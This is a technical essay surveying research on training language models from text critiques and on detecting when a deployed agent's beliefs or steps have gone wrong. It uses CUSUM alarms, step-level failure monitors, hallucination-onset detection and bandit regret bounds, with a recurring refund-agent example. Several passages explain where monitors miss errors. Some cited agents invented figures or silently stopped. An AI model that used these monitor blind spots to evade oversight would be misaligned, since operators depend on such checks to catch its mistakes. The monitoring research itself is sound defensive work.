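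On Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle, first-attempt accuracy was 37.3% with GRPO, 80.2% with self-distillation and 88.0% with feedback modeling. Replacing the critiques with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect removed much of the gain from self-distillation, so the content of the critiques mattered. The critiques came from a larger model and may have included knowledge that the smaller model lacked, so a critic of the same size might help less.

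Song and colleagues also trained the small model with GRPO across both attempts, with the critique in between. First-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves was then 35.2%, no better than without critiques. The model had learned to use a critique, but not to avoid the mistake beforehand. On a different puzzle, however, the same training reached 95.0%.

A full solution may not be the best feedback for training, even though it is the most informative kind in the four-level table. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 19.72% with pass-or-fail rewards, 30.56% when the self-teacher saw a reference solution, and 35.83% when the self-teacher saw a critique that followed the model's own steps. These accuracies are for problems the model had not trained on, whereas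 the table counts the attempts needed to solve one problem.

Kara and Ersoy attribute the five-point gap between the critique and the reference solution to wording. A reference solution usually uses a different method and notation from the model's answer, so the self-teacher lowers the probability of nearly every token in that answer, including the correct steps. The critique copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, which concentrated the signal near the error. Just writing "This step is correct" did not work, because the self-teacher then drifted from the original wording. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set had only 30 problems and Kara and Ersoy report the best result from any point in training.

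Even a self-teacher that performs better than the model can make the model worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves this for the kind of update SDPO uses, with an example of three actions that earn 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the model chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, for an average reward of 0.40, and the self-teacher chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 1% and 49%, for an average of 0.505.

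The update multiplies each action's probability by a small power of the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the model's, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The middle action has by far the lowest ratio, so it loses the most probability, some of which goes to the worst action. With a power of 0.1, the new probabilities are about 14%, 48% and 38%, and the average reward falls to 0.38. Moving every probability a tenth of the way to the self-teacher's would have raised the average reward to 0.41.

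Agrawal and colleagues' DistIL changes the training objective so that a small training step moves the model directly towards the self-teacher. It builds on DAgger, an older method in which an expert advises the learner on situations it gets into itself. DistIL also passes later disagreements back to the earlier tokens that led to them. In a comparison on LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%, so SDPO already achieved most of the improvement over GRPO.

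### Where the gains shrink

How much more a model learns from text than from a bare outcome depends on how well it can read the text. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of text grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older model. Mixing GRPO's advantage estimates into SDPO helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

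Gains are also smaller in competition mathematics. On the MATH500 benchmark, Song and colleagues' methods scored 54.8% and 56.7% after training on one data set, compared with 52.6% for GRPO. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, they scored 8.8% and 8.3%, compared with 5.8% for GRPO, a difference of less than one problem.

Agrawal and colleagues trained on 738 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had never solved in 512 attempts, with the solutions as feedback. GRPO left the model unchanged because every attempt failed. DistIL raised the model's average on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 55.3%, while training it just to copy the solutions lowered that average to 43.1%. With DistIL, the stronger Qwen3-8B gained only half a point on AIME 2024 and 0.6 points on the Minerva benchmark.

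As a model improves, it less often fails every attempt in a group, the case in which it can learn only from text. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, with 16 attempts per problem, 18.5% of groups contain no success at a pass rate of 0.1, but only 2.8% at 0.2. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO for correct attempts and self-distillation for failed ones. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) identifies another drawback of SDPO, which is that it gives all problems equal weight, while GRPO's updates are largest on problems of medium difficulty. The paper proposes multiplying SDPO's token-level signal by GRPO's weighting.

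Studies disagree about whether self-distillation improves a model's reasoning or removes useful parts of it. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were more accurate than GRPO's and on average less than a third as long, and they considered the missing "Hmm" and "Wait" filler. According to *Rebellious Student* (2026), such words are critical for robust reasoning in mathematics, and suppressing them can destabilise training. SDPO's score fell to zero within 20 steps with Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no training after pretraining. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) reports a related collapse in a rival method, whose outputs had lost nearly all their variety by step 250. The paper's own method avoided this by combining self-distillation with rewards and reducing the self-teacher's influence over time. The first two papers' findings are compatible if the words are filler on some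 tasks and part of the reasoning on others, but none of these experiments separates those cases.

### When feedback is worse than none

Hübotter and colleagues note that a model may be unable to learn from misleading feedback. Such feedback does harm real agents, although an ideal agent would never be worse off for receiving it, because it could give the feedback as little weight as it deserved. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with the same prompts, tools and number of steps under three conditions, in which the tools returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence about the task.

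The table gives results for HotpotQA, where an agent combines facts from several pages; FEVER, where it checks factual claims; and GSM8K, where it solves arithmetic problems with a calculator. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 100, and the others are percentages correct. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of tasks that must come with correct feedback for the agent to do as well as it would with no feedback, if the remaining tasks come with misleading feedback throughout.

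| Task and model | Correct | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

Misleading feedback was worse than none in every row. GPT-4o, the stronger model, has the higher break-even share on HotpotQA because it answers more questions correctly on its own. It therefore gains less from correct evidence and loses more when it follows false evidence.

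The false evidence in the main HotpotQA test consisted of paragraphs from the wrong pages, which an attentive reader might have noticed. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues instead used plausible pages on related topics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, below the 22.3 it reached with no evidence. But it scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later ones returned correct evidence. In this experiment, feedback was worse than none when it stayed misleading and the agent had no correct evidence to help it recover.

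A simple warning that the tools might be unreliable brought modest gains. Another defence repeated each query and accepted the result only if the answers agreed. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the false evidence at high levels of corruption, but this left the agent with only its own knowledge, so the agent's score rose little. The same defence hurt Llama-3.1-8B's performance. Expressing doubt did not protect agents either, since Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in the runs that failed. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, and the GPT-4o test used only 100 questions, so the break-even shares may not apply to current agents.

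If the refund agent rejects a bad correction, it returns to the 30-day window, which is also wrong. But believing a bad correction can cause new mistakes. If a reviewer types "4 days" instead of "14 days", an agent that believes it will refuse every valid refund from day 5 through day 14. A bare "wrong" on one decision could not have changed the agent's belief that much.

Random reviewer errors mainly slow the agent's learning, if the agent allows for them. If the reviewer marks one decision in ten wrongly, the probability that a day-20 refund is reversed is 90% if the window has changed and 11.6% if it hasn't. A reversal therefore multiplies the odds of a change by about 8 instead of 50. An agent that gave a change a 1% probability beforehand now gives it 7% instead of 34%. A second reversal on another request, with an independent chance of error, raises this to 38%. If the reviewer is using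 an outdated policy sheet, the errors are not independent, and more marks based on the same sheet will not reveal them.

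## How long it takes to notice that a belief is wrong

One reversed refund may be an ordinary mistake, but ten reversals in a hundred reviews would be strong evidence of an outdated policy. Change detection is the branch of statistics that studies when such evidence justifies an alarm. It grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and hospitals now use it to monitor surgeons.

Waiting for more evidence before investigating makes false alarms rarer but delays the discovery of a wrong belief. Suppose the retailer investigates the agent's policy after each mistake a reviewer finds. With the outdated window, 7% of decisions are wrong, so the first mistake turns up after about 14 reviews. But an agent with the right window still gets 2% wrong, so the retailer would also investigate needlessly about once every 50 reviews.

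### Adding up the evidence

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review the theory of a standard alarm rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The rule keeps a running score S, which starts at zero. After observation xₜ, the new score is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[P₁(xₜ) / P₀(xₜ)])

where P₀ gives the probability of the observation before the change and P₁ the probability after it. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold b.

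When reviewers check a refund, a mistake adds ln(0.07/0.02), or 1.25, to the score, and a correct decision subtracts 0.05. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formulas for surgical complications. If reviewers find a mistake, then ten correct decisions, then another mistake, the score goes from 0 to 1.25, down to 0.73 and up to 1.98.

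One mistake raises the score as much as 24 correct decisions lower it. An agent with the right window makes about one mistake in 50 reviews, so its score keeps falling back to zero. An agent with the outdated window makes one in 14, and its score rises by 0.039 per review on average. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses an equivalent form in which each mistake adds 1 and each review subtracts a fixed amount, which is 0.04 here. The score therefore tends to rise whenever the error rate exceeds 4%.

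The CUSUM score cannot fall below zero, so a long good record does not hide a later problem. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared CUSUM with a chart that totals expected minus actual deaths among a surgeon's patients. In one simulation the death rate was the expected 10%, except that patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, every CUSUM chart was over its limit, compared with 32% of the charts of totals.

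### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast an alarm can be. Let A be the average number of observations between false alarms, and measure the KL divergence in nats. For large A, the average delay of the best possible rule is about

delay ≈ ln(A) / D(P₁‖P₀)

After the change, each observation raises the score by the divergence on average, so dividing ln(A) by the divergence gives the number of observations it takes for the score to rise from zero to ln(A).

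A threshold of ln(A) keeps false alarms at least A observations apart on average. This follows from a bound on a simpler test, which starts at one particular observation and adds up the log ratios without resetting. If nothing has changed, the probability that its total ever reaches b is at most e^(−b). CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a test at every observation and raising the alarm when any of them reaches b. Lorden proved that the average time to a false alarm is then at least e^b, which equals A when b is ln(A).

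He also proved that no other rule has a shorter delay as A becomes very large, when delay is averaged after the least favourable run of observations before the change. Fifteen years later George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is the best rule by this standard for every A, provided its threshold is set to give exactly that A.

In the formula, doubling the evidence in each observation halves the delay, but making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of observations to it.

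### How long the refund agent goes unnoticed

For an error rate that rises from 2% to 7%, the divergence is 0.039 nats per review, the same quantity as the earlier 0.056 bits. Suppose the retailer accepts one false alarm in 10,000 reviews, which is one in 500 days at 20 reviews a day. Then

ln(10,000) / 0.039 = 9.21 / 0.039 ≈ 236 reviews

At 20 reviews a day, noticing the mistake takes 12 days, during which the agent pays about 236 wrong refunds. Accepting a false alarm every 50 days instead of every 500 would save 59 reviews, or three days.

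If reviewers name the broken rule, the agent can learn that its belief is wrong from the first affected request they review. One request in 20 falls in the disputed range, so finding one takes 20 reviews on average. That takes one day, during which the agent makes 20 wrong refunds.

These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements. They assume that reviewers pick decisions at random, know the current policy, never mark a decision wrongly and report immediately. They also assume that mistakes occur independently and that the retailer knows both error rates in advance. The next table relaxes some of these assumptions, with A still at 10,000 and 20 reviews a day.

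| What reviewers report | Nats per review | Reviews to alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, with one mark in ten incorrect | 0.007 | 1,290 | 65 |
| Right or wrong | 0.039 | 236 | 12 |
| Right or wrong, if ordinary mistakes fall to 0.5% | 0.083 | 111 | 6 |
| The broken rule, with one false report in 10,000 reviews | 0.26 | 35 | 2 |
| The broken rule, always correctly | no limit | 20 | 1 |

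Random reviewer errors lengthen the delay more than fivefold because a five-point rise in the error rate is hard to detect among a much larger number of false marks. The delay is shorter when the agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes, such as wrong dates or product categories, because errors caused by an outdated policy are then easier to spot.

The figure of 236 is cautious. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the same guarantee, that a threshold of b gives more than e^b observations between false alarms, but the actual number can be far higher. In one of Steiner and Woodall's surgical examples, a threshold of 2.9 gives about 1,300 patients between false alarms, although the guarantee would require a threshold of ln(1,300), or 7.2. For the refund agent, a threshold of a little over 5 should be enough for 10,000 reviews between false alarms. The average delay would then be about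 120 reviews, or six days, which is still six times as long as with reviewers who name the rule.

A chart also works best for the size of change it was designed to detect. Steiner and Woodall set their charts to detect a doubling of the odds of death, then raised the simulated death rate from 10% to only 12.5%. After 100 patients, 12% of the charts were over their limit. If the charts had been designed for the smaller change, 15% would have been over, so the change was hard to detect mostly because it was small.

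Another model can supply some of the labels in place of reviewers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines such labels with a small number of human ones. In its test, the questions became too hard for the monitored model partway through. The extra labels significantly shortened the average time to the alarm, and the false-alarm rate stayed below its target. More accurate labelling models made the estimates more precise. If the labelling model shared the agent's belief about the 30-day window, it would approve the same refunds, so it would probably help the retailer very little.

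### Monitoring the agent's own steps

An agent's steps produce data within seconds and without reviewers, so a monitor could look for changes in that data instead. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested this on 2,823 agent runs. The agents used three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three software frameworks. Dubey deliberately caused the failure in many of the runs, for instance by corrupting a document or trapping the agent in a loop, and so knew at which step it began.

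At each step, the monitor takes in a numerical representation of the agent's text, the agent's uncertainty about its tokens, and records of its actions, such as which tool it used and whether an error occurred. A small recurrent network predicts the next step's data from the steps so far. Its internal connections are random and fixed, so training fits only the output layer, which takes 1.7 seconds and uses only healthy runs.

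A large prediction error means that the step was unusual. Each kind of data has its own CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the size of the prediction error relative to healthy runs, and κ is a fixed allowance that stops ordinary variation from adding up. The alarm goes off when the highest of the three scores crosses a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of healthy runs would cross it. This takes less than a millisecond per step. The monitor has no data from failures, so it has no P₁ and cannot use the log ratio from Page's rule, which means that Lorden's guarantee does not carry over.

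Adding up evidence helped most when a run continued long after the failure began. Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with one that measures how far each step lies from healthy data, without using earlier steps. The table shows how much more often the accumulating monitor detected failures in 1,002 runs where they were deliberately introduced.

| Steps left after the failure began | Gain in detection rate |
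|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Many failures leave too few steps for this. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that other researchers built, 61% of the 771 failures ended within three steps, and only 53 had nine or more steps left. The monitor detected about half of those 53, but only 4.8% of all the failures.

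The monitor also depended heavily on calibration. Dubey measured how well it separated failed from healthy runs with the AUROC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random healthy one, where chance is 0.5. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.527 on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, it scored 0.885. An operator who changes the agent's model or tools therefore needs to recalibrate on new healthy runs before relying on the alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a real alarm also means conditions have changed, so the operator may have to rebuild the old calibration.

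The usual alternative is a second language model that judges the agent's work. In Dubey's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in the same data, so the two methods complement each other.

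### Simple checks and rollback

Dubey's most reliable detectors used no statistics and needed neither a threshold nor a record of healthy runs. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. A coverage check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. A third compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return.

At the agents' normal settings, the check on totals caught 60% of failures, and adding the coverage check raised this to 96%. Neither flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% of the same failures and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs (17%).

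Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the results were biased in the checks' favour. On 120 new runs, without any adjustment, the checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the coverage check, and again flagged no healthy run. They also caught all 110 failures of a Llama agent. The checks raised no false alarms in 63 runs, but the true rate could still be up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence, so a retailer with 400 requests a day might see some false alarms.

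The check on tool results was especially fast. Of its 218 correct alarms, 215 came within one step of the failure. It caught only 46% of the runs with corrupted context, but it raised no false alarms in the 1,825 healthy runs.

Dubey then tried to repair 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer. The system restarted each run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, with different kinds of help. Some runs would succeed on a second attempt by luck, so Dubey included a version with no help.

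| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just a fresh attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use a calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The failed check and the recomputed values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |

After Dubey corrected for multiple comparisons, telling the agent which check had failed was the only kind of help that clearly worked better than a fresh attempt. Across all 120 runs, it raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and didn't cause any correct run to fail.

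The recomputed values did not help, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. These agents already had the facts they needed and had mostly miscalculated, so they may have needed to know where the error was more than what the correct value was. This could explain why the result differs from the earlier experiments, in which richer feedback helped more. The gap between 45% and 36% is only five runs, too few to show that the values did any harm.

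Rollback helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. In a smaller test with 25 deliberately introduced failures, the monitor's alarms triggered retries, which repaired four of the five runs that had drifted from their goal but none of the other failures. When a tool was broken, retrying returned the same broken result. Similarly, a refund agent that goes back a few steps and rereads the same outdated policy document will approve the same refund again.

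### Noticing the onset of a hallucination

The same theory applies within a single answer, where the change to detect is the moment a language model starts to hallucinate, which here means writing claims that its sources do not support. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) calculated how quickly a detector could notice this change, using data from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the hallucinated passages.

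Itkin described each token by 33 measurements, such as how probable it was and whether it contradicted the source. Itkin estimates that these measurements differ between faithful and hallucinated tokens by 3.5 nats per token, about 90 times the evidence in a refund review. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

Actual detectors were much slower. The fastest, a recurrent network whose output fed a CUSUM test, caught only 24% of hallucinations and took 11.5 tokens to detect those. A linear classifier that scored each token separately caught 31% and took 30.8 tokens. Since hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average, even the fastest detector's alarm often comes after the passage has ended.

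A detector that catches only the obvious cases can look fast, so Itkin also counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, which raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Counting misses this way matters less for the refund agent, because its error continues until somebody fixes it, and a CUSUM that misses it one week can still catch it the next.

Most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens arises because the detector condenses 33 measurements into one score. That score keeps only 0.78 nats of the 3.5, which alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two is there because successive scores overlap heavily, while the formula assumes independent observations. Adding measurements with 0.83 nats of new evidence did not speed up detection, because the trained score did not incorporate them. The 3.5 figure is also uncertain, since another method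 gave 2.8 nats, for a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens.

The delay therefore depends on how much evidence a monitor uses, not on how much its input contains. If reviewers write "the window is now 14 days" but the retailer's monitor counts only "wrong" marks, the delay is still 236 reviews.

A stricter alarm rule does not make the first alarm earlier. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that require 16 or 64 suspicious tokens in a row. This allowed a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate, so the detectors flagged more of the tokens that preceded a failure. But the first alarm came no sooner, because it could not go off until the run of tokens was complete.

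### Errors that no statistical monitor sees

If an error leaves the monitored data unchanged, the divergence is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay.

Dubey notes that a monitor of the agent's steps cannot detect a plausible but false number, and that finding one requires an outside reference. In Dubey's experiments, the monitor often missed failures that occurred naturally. Of 30 runs without deliberate failures, 11 went wrong. The agent stopped without an answer in seven, invented a count in three, and mixed in unsupported material in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts and gave false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check for a missing answer caught all seven silent stops.

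Some signals improve as the agent becomes less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models track budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100-turn conversations, with a question at each turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Meanwhile, the similarity between GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its measured logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has adopted a wrong figure can still reason consistently from it. Models from late 2026 are much more capable and may lose track less often, but their consistency would be no better as evidence that a belief is true.

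Şenol's conversations also had no period of normal accuracy to use as a baseline, since accuracy began to fall at the first turn. The retailer would have the same problem with the refund agent if it started its CUSUM after the policy change and used the agent's record so far as the baseline. The baseline error rate would then be 7%, and the agent would keep making errors at that rate, so the CUSUM would have no increase to detect.

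Even where accuracy is visible, one conversation gives little evidence of whether it has fallen. Şenol calculated how far accuracy must fall from 80% for a single test on the last 20 answers to detect the drop four times in five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The drop must be at least 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six conversations combined and 5 for eighteen. This threshold shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations. In a simulation of the continuous monitoring Şenol used, one conversation was enough to detect only drops of about 50 points. A retailer should therefore combine reviews from different customers, as the refund calculation does.

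A monitor that watches only the agent's behaviour cannot detect the 30-day window, because the agent looks up orders, calls the payment tool and writes fluent emails just as it did before the policy changed. If somebody has entered the new limit, a simple check that compares each approval with the retailer's current policy would catch the first affected request, which arrives after 72 minutes on average.

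## Delayed, pooled and missing feedback

The estimates of detection delay assumed that reviewers report immediately, mark each decision separately and can check any decision. But feedback may arrive weeks late, combine many decisions into one number, or never arrive for some of the agent's choices. Bandit theory shows how much each of these problems increases regret. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes how developers already use bandit algorithms to choose among models, tools and prompts.

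### Late results

Suppose the refund agent offers 20 customers a day either store credit, which 60% would accept, or a repair, which 50% would accept. It learns each answer 30 days later, so it is always waiting for 600 answers. At worst, it offers 600 customers a repair before it learns that store credit does better. On average, 60 more of them would have accepted store credit, so the delay adds at most 60 lost acceptances, however long the agent runs.

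Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that delay adds a limited amount to regret in this way when each option's rewards are random with unchanging probabilities. Their method takes an algorithm built for immediate feedback and keeps a queue of results for each option. When the algorithm picks an option, it receives a result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps taking that option in the real world until a result arrives. The algorithm thus runs as if there were no delay, and

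regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

where Δᵢ is the average reward lost by taking option i instead of the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results for option i outstanding at once.

The method works because a month-old answer is as informative as a new one. It also requires that the delay not depend on the answer. If customers who reject an offer reply at once and those who accept it take a week, the agent's early results will be mostly rejections.

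Old results are less useful when rewards follow no fixed probabilities. Theorists call such problems adversarial, because a guarantee must hold even if an opponent chose the rewards to make the agent do badly. Joulani and colleagues handled them by running several copies of an algorithm in turn. Each copy waits for its own result before it chooses again. With a delay of 100 rounds, there are 101 copies, and each learns from only one round in 101. If regret without delay grows with √T, total regret with this delay is about ten times as large. So delay multiplies regret here, although Joulani and colleagues could not prove that it must do so for every bandit algorithm.

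Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, let a single algorithm use every result as soon as it arrives. Its regret is at most of order

√(KT) + √(D log K)

where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds and D the sum of all the delays. With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and every result 100 rounds late, D is a million. The two terms are then about 316 and 1,517, ignoring constants. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor when all delays are equal.

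The 1,517 comes from treating the run as 100 blocks of 100 rounds. The agent learns nothing about a block until it is over, so it effectively makes 100 decisions, each applying to 100 rounds. Even if it then saw the results of all ten options, its regret would be of order 100 × √(100 × log 10), which is 1,517. The delay term exceeds the ordinary one when the delay is longer than K / log K rounds, or just over four with ten options.

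The constants matter over a run this short. Zimmert and Seldin prove a limit of 4√(KT) + √(8D log K), which is about 5,560 here, while an agent that learned nothing could lose at most 10,000.

A few very late results need not do much harm. If 100 of the 10,000 results take 5,000 rounds each and the rest are immediate, the delay term is about 1,070. Zimmert and Seldin's refined version stops counting a result towards the total delay once the wait exceeds a threshold. At worst the agent loses one point on each of those 100 rounds, so the term falls to about 100. The algorithm does not need advance information about which results will be late.

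An operator may not know whether rewards are random or adversarial. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) belongs to a line of research on algorithms that do well in both cases. But all these bounds compare the agent with one fixed option, so they do not cover policy changes, and after each change the agent must wait the full delay again for feedback. If the retailer changed its return window every 90 days and reports came 30 days late, an agent that relied on those reports would use an outdated window at least a third of the time.

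### One score for many decisions

The finance department's monthly report is late and gives only a total for wrong payments, without linking it to particular decisions. For late results that arrive added together and unlabelled, Zimmert and Seldin cite a bound of order √(K d T log K), where d is the longest delay. With the same 10 options, 10,000 rounds and delay of 100, the bound is about 4,800, compared with about 1,830 when each result has a label.

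Coding agents face a similar problem when they work for dozens of turns and then receive one score from the final tests. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*. They used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs and can discourage habits such as investigating a bug long after the cause is clear. Their algorithm chooses one of several steering settings at each turn but receives only the total reward for the task.

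The simple solution is to use one setting for a whole task, so that the total can be attributed to that setting. A standard bandit algorithm, EXP3, can then treat each task as one round. It learns slowly, because a task of 100 turns gives one result instead of 100, and it cannot change the setting during a task.

Luan and colleagues' algorithm also receives a hint at each turn that predicts the reward from every setting. It chooses a setting by combining the hints with its record from earlier tasks. When the task ends, it subtracts the predicted rewards from the actual total. If the agent used one setting throughout, the difference measures how wrong the hints were about that setting. The algorithm uses this difference to correct the setting's record, with more weight if such tasks are rare. It learns nothing about hint errors from tasks with mixed settings, so it draws its random numbers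 only once per task to make a change of setting less likely.

The main term of its regret is of order √(KV), where V is the sum of the squared hint errors, multiplied by the length of each task. Luan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. The table applies the bounds to 8 settings and 10,000 tasks of 100 turns each, with a reward between 0 and 1 per turn.

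| Feedback | Regret bound, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| A result for each turn, at once | 2,800 |
| A result for each turn, at the end of the task | 13,000 |
| One total per task | 40,800 |
| One total per task, and hints that are off by 0.1 | 8,500 |

Adding up the results causes more loss here than delaying them, and fairly accurate hints recover most of the loss. About two thirds of the 8,500 comes from a secondary term that does not depend on the hints and grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns.

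The gains on real tasks were smaller. Luan and colleagues steered an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. With the better of two steering methods, a fixed setting and EXP3 each solved 62.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the algorithm with hints solved 65.0%. On Terminal-Bench, the fixed setting solved 32.6%, EXP3 solved 31.5%, and the algorithm with hints solved 34.8%, only two more tasks than the fixed setting.

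In Luan and colleagues' simulations, one setting was clearly best throughout. After ten million turns, the self-tuning version of their algorithm had far less regret than EXP3, but its regret hardly changed when they replaced the hints with random numbers. The advantage in these simulations must therefore have come mostly from how the algorithm learned from the totals.

For the refund agent, a hint could be an automatic estimate, made under the current policy, of whether each payment was valid.

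### Results that never arrive

Some evidence never arrives. The theory of partial monitoring describes such problems with two tables, one for the loss and one for the signal that each combination of action and outcome produces. The agent knows both tables but sees only the signal. In a bandit problem, the signal is the loss of the chosen action.

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) showed that nearly all games with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes, defined by how fast the best possible algorithm's worst-case regret grows. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) extended the classification to the remaining games. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) lists the six papers, from 2001 to 2019, that together contain the full proof.

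| Class | Regret grows as | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures ignore constants and logarithms. A game's class depends on both its signals and its losses, because an agent only needs evidence that affects its choice. In a trivial game, one action is best whatever happens, so the agent has nothing to learn. In an easy game, it can compare two competing actions using the signals it gets when they are about equally good. In a hard game, it has to take another, worse action to compare them. In a hopeless game, no action provides the evidence needed to compare them.

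The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off. Suppose the agent takes the informative but costly action m times and loses up to one point each time. Its estimate of the difference between the competing actions is then off by about 1/√m, and it may lose that much in every remaining round. The total is roughly

m + T/√m

which is smallest when m is of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, the best m is about 290. In an easy game, the agent avoids most of this cost because it collects evidence while taking actions that are nearly the best.

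Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the classes with a spam filter that never learns whether it classified an email correctly. A mistake incurs a loss of 1. The filter can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals what the email was. If c is zero, it can always give that answer and have no regret. If c is above zero but at most 1/2, regret grows as √T. When spam and ordinary email are equally likely, a guess has an average loss of 1/2, so "don't know" is at least as good as guessing when the filter is most uncertain. If c is above 1/2, that answer is never the best choice, and regret grows as T^(2/3).

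Without the "don't know" option, the filter can't reliably learn which emails are spam. It receives the same signal whether all the emails are spam or none are, so in one of those cases it is wrong at least half the time, however long it runs.

A game can be hopeless even if its signals are often informative. In an example from Bartók and colleagues, two actions have these losses under six outcomes:

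| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from action A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss from action B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The signal identifies outcomes 1 to 4 but is the same for 5 and 6. Suppose outcome 1 occurs 45% of the time. If the rest are all outcome 5, action A is better by 0.6 points per round, and if they are all outcome 6, action B is better by 0.5. The agent sees the same signals in both cases, so however it divides its choices between A and B, in one of them it loses at least 0.27 points per round compared with always choosing the better action, or about 2,700 points over 10,000 rounds.

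The difficulty of the refund agent's game depends on when customers complain. If they complain after every wrong refusal and never otherwise, each refusal reveals whether the refund was due, and the game is easy. If they complain equally often about correct and wrong refusals, and never about approvals, the game is hopeless without a reviewer.

### Beliefs that protect themselves

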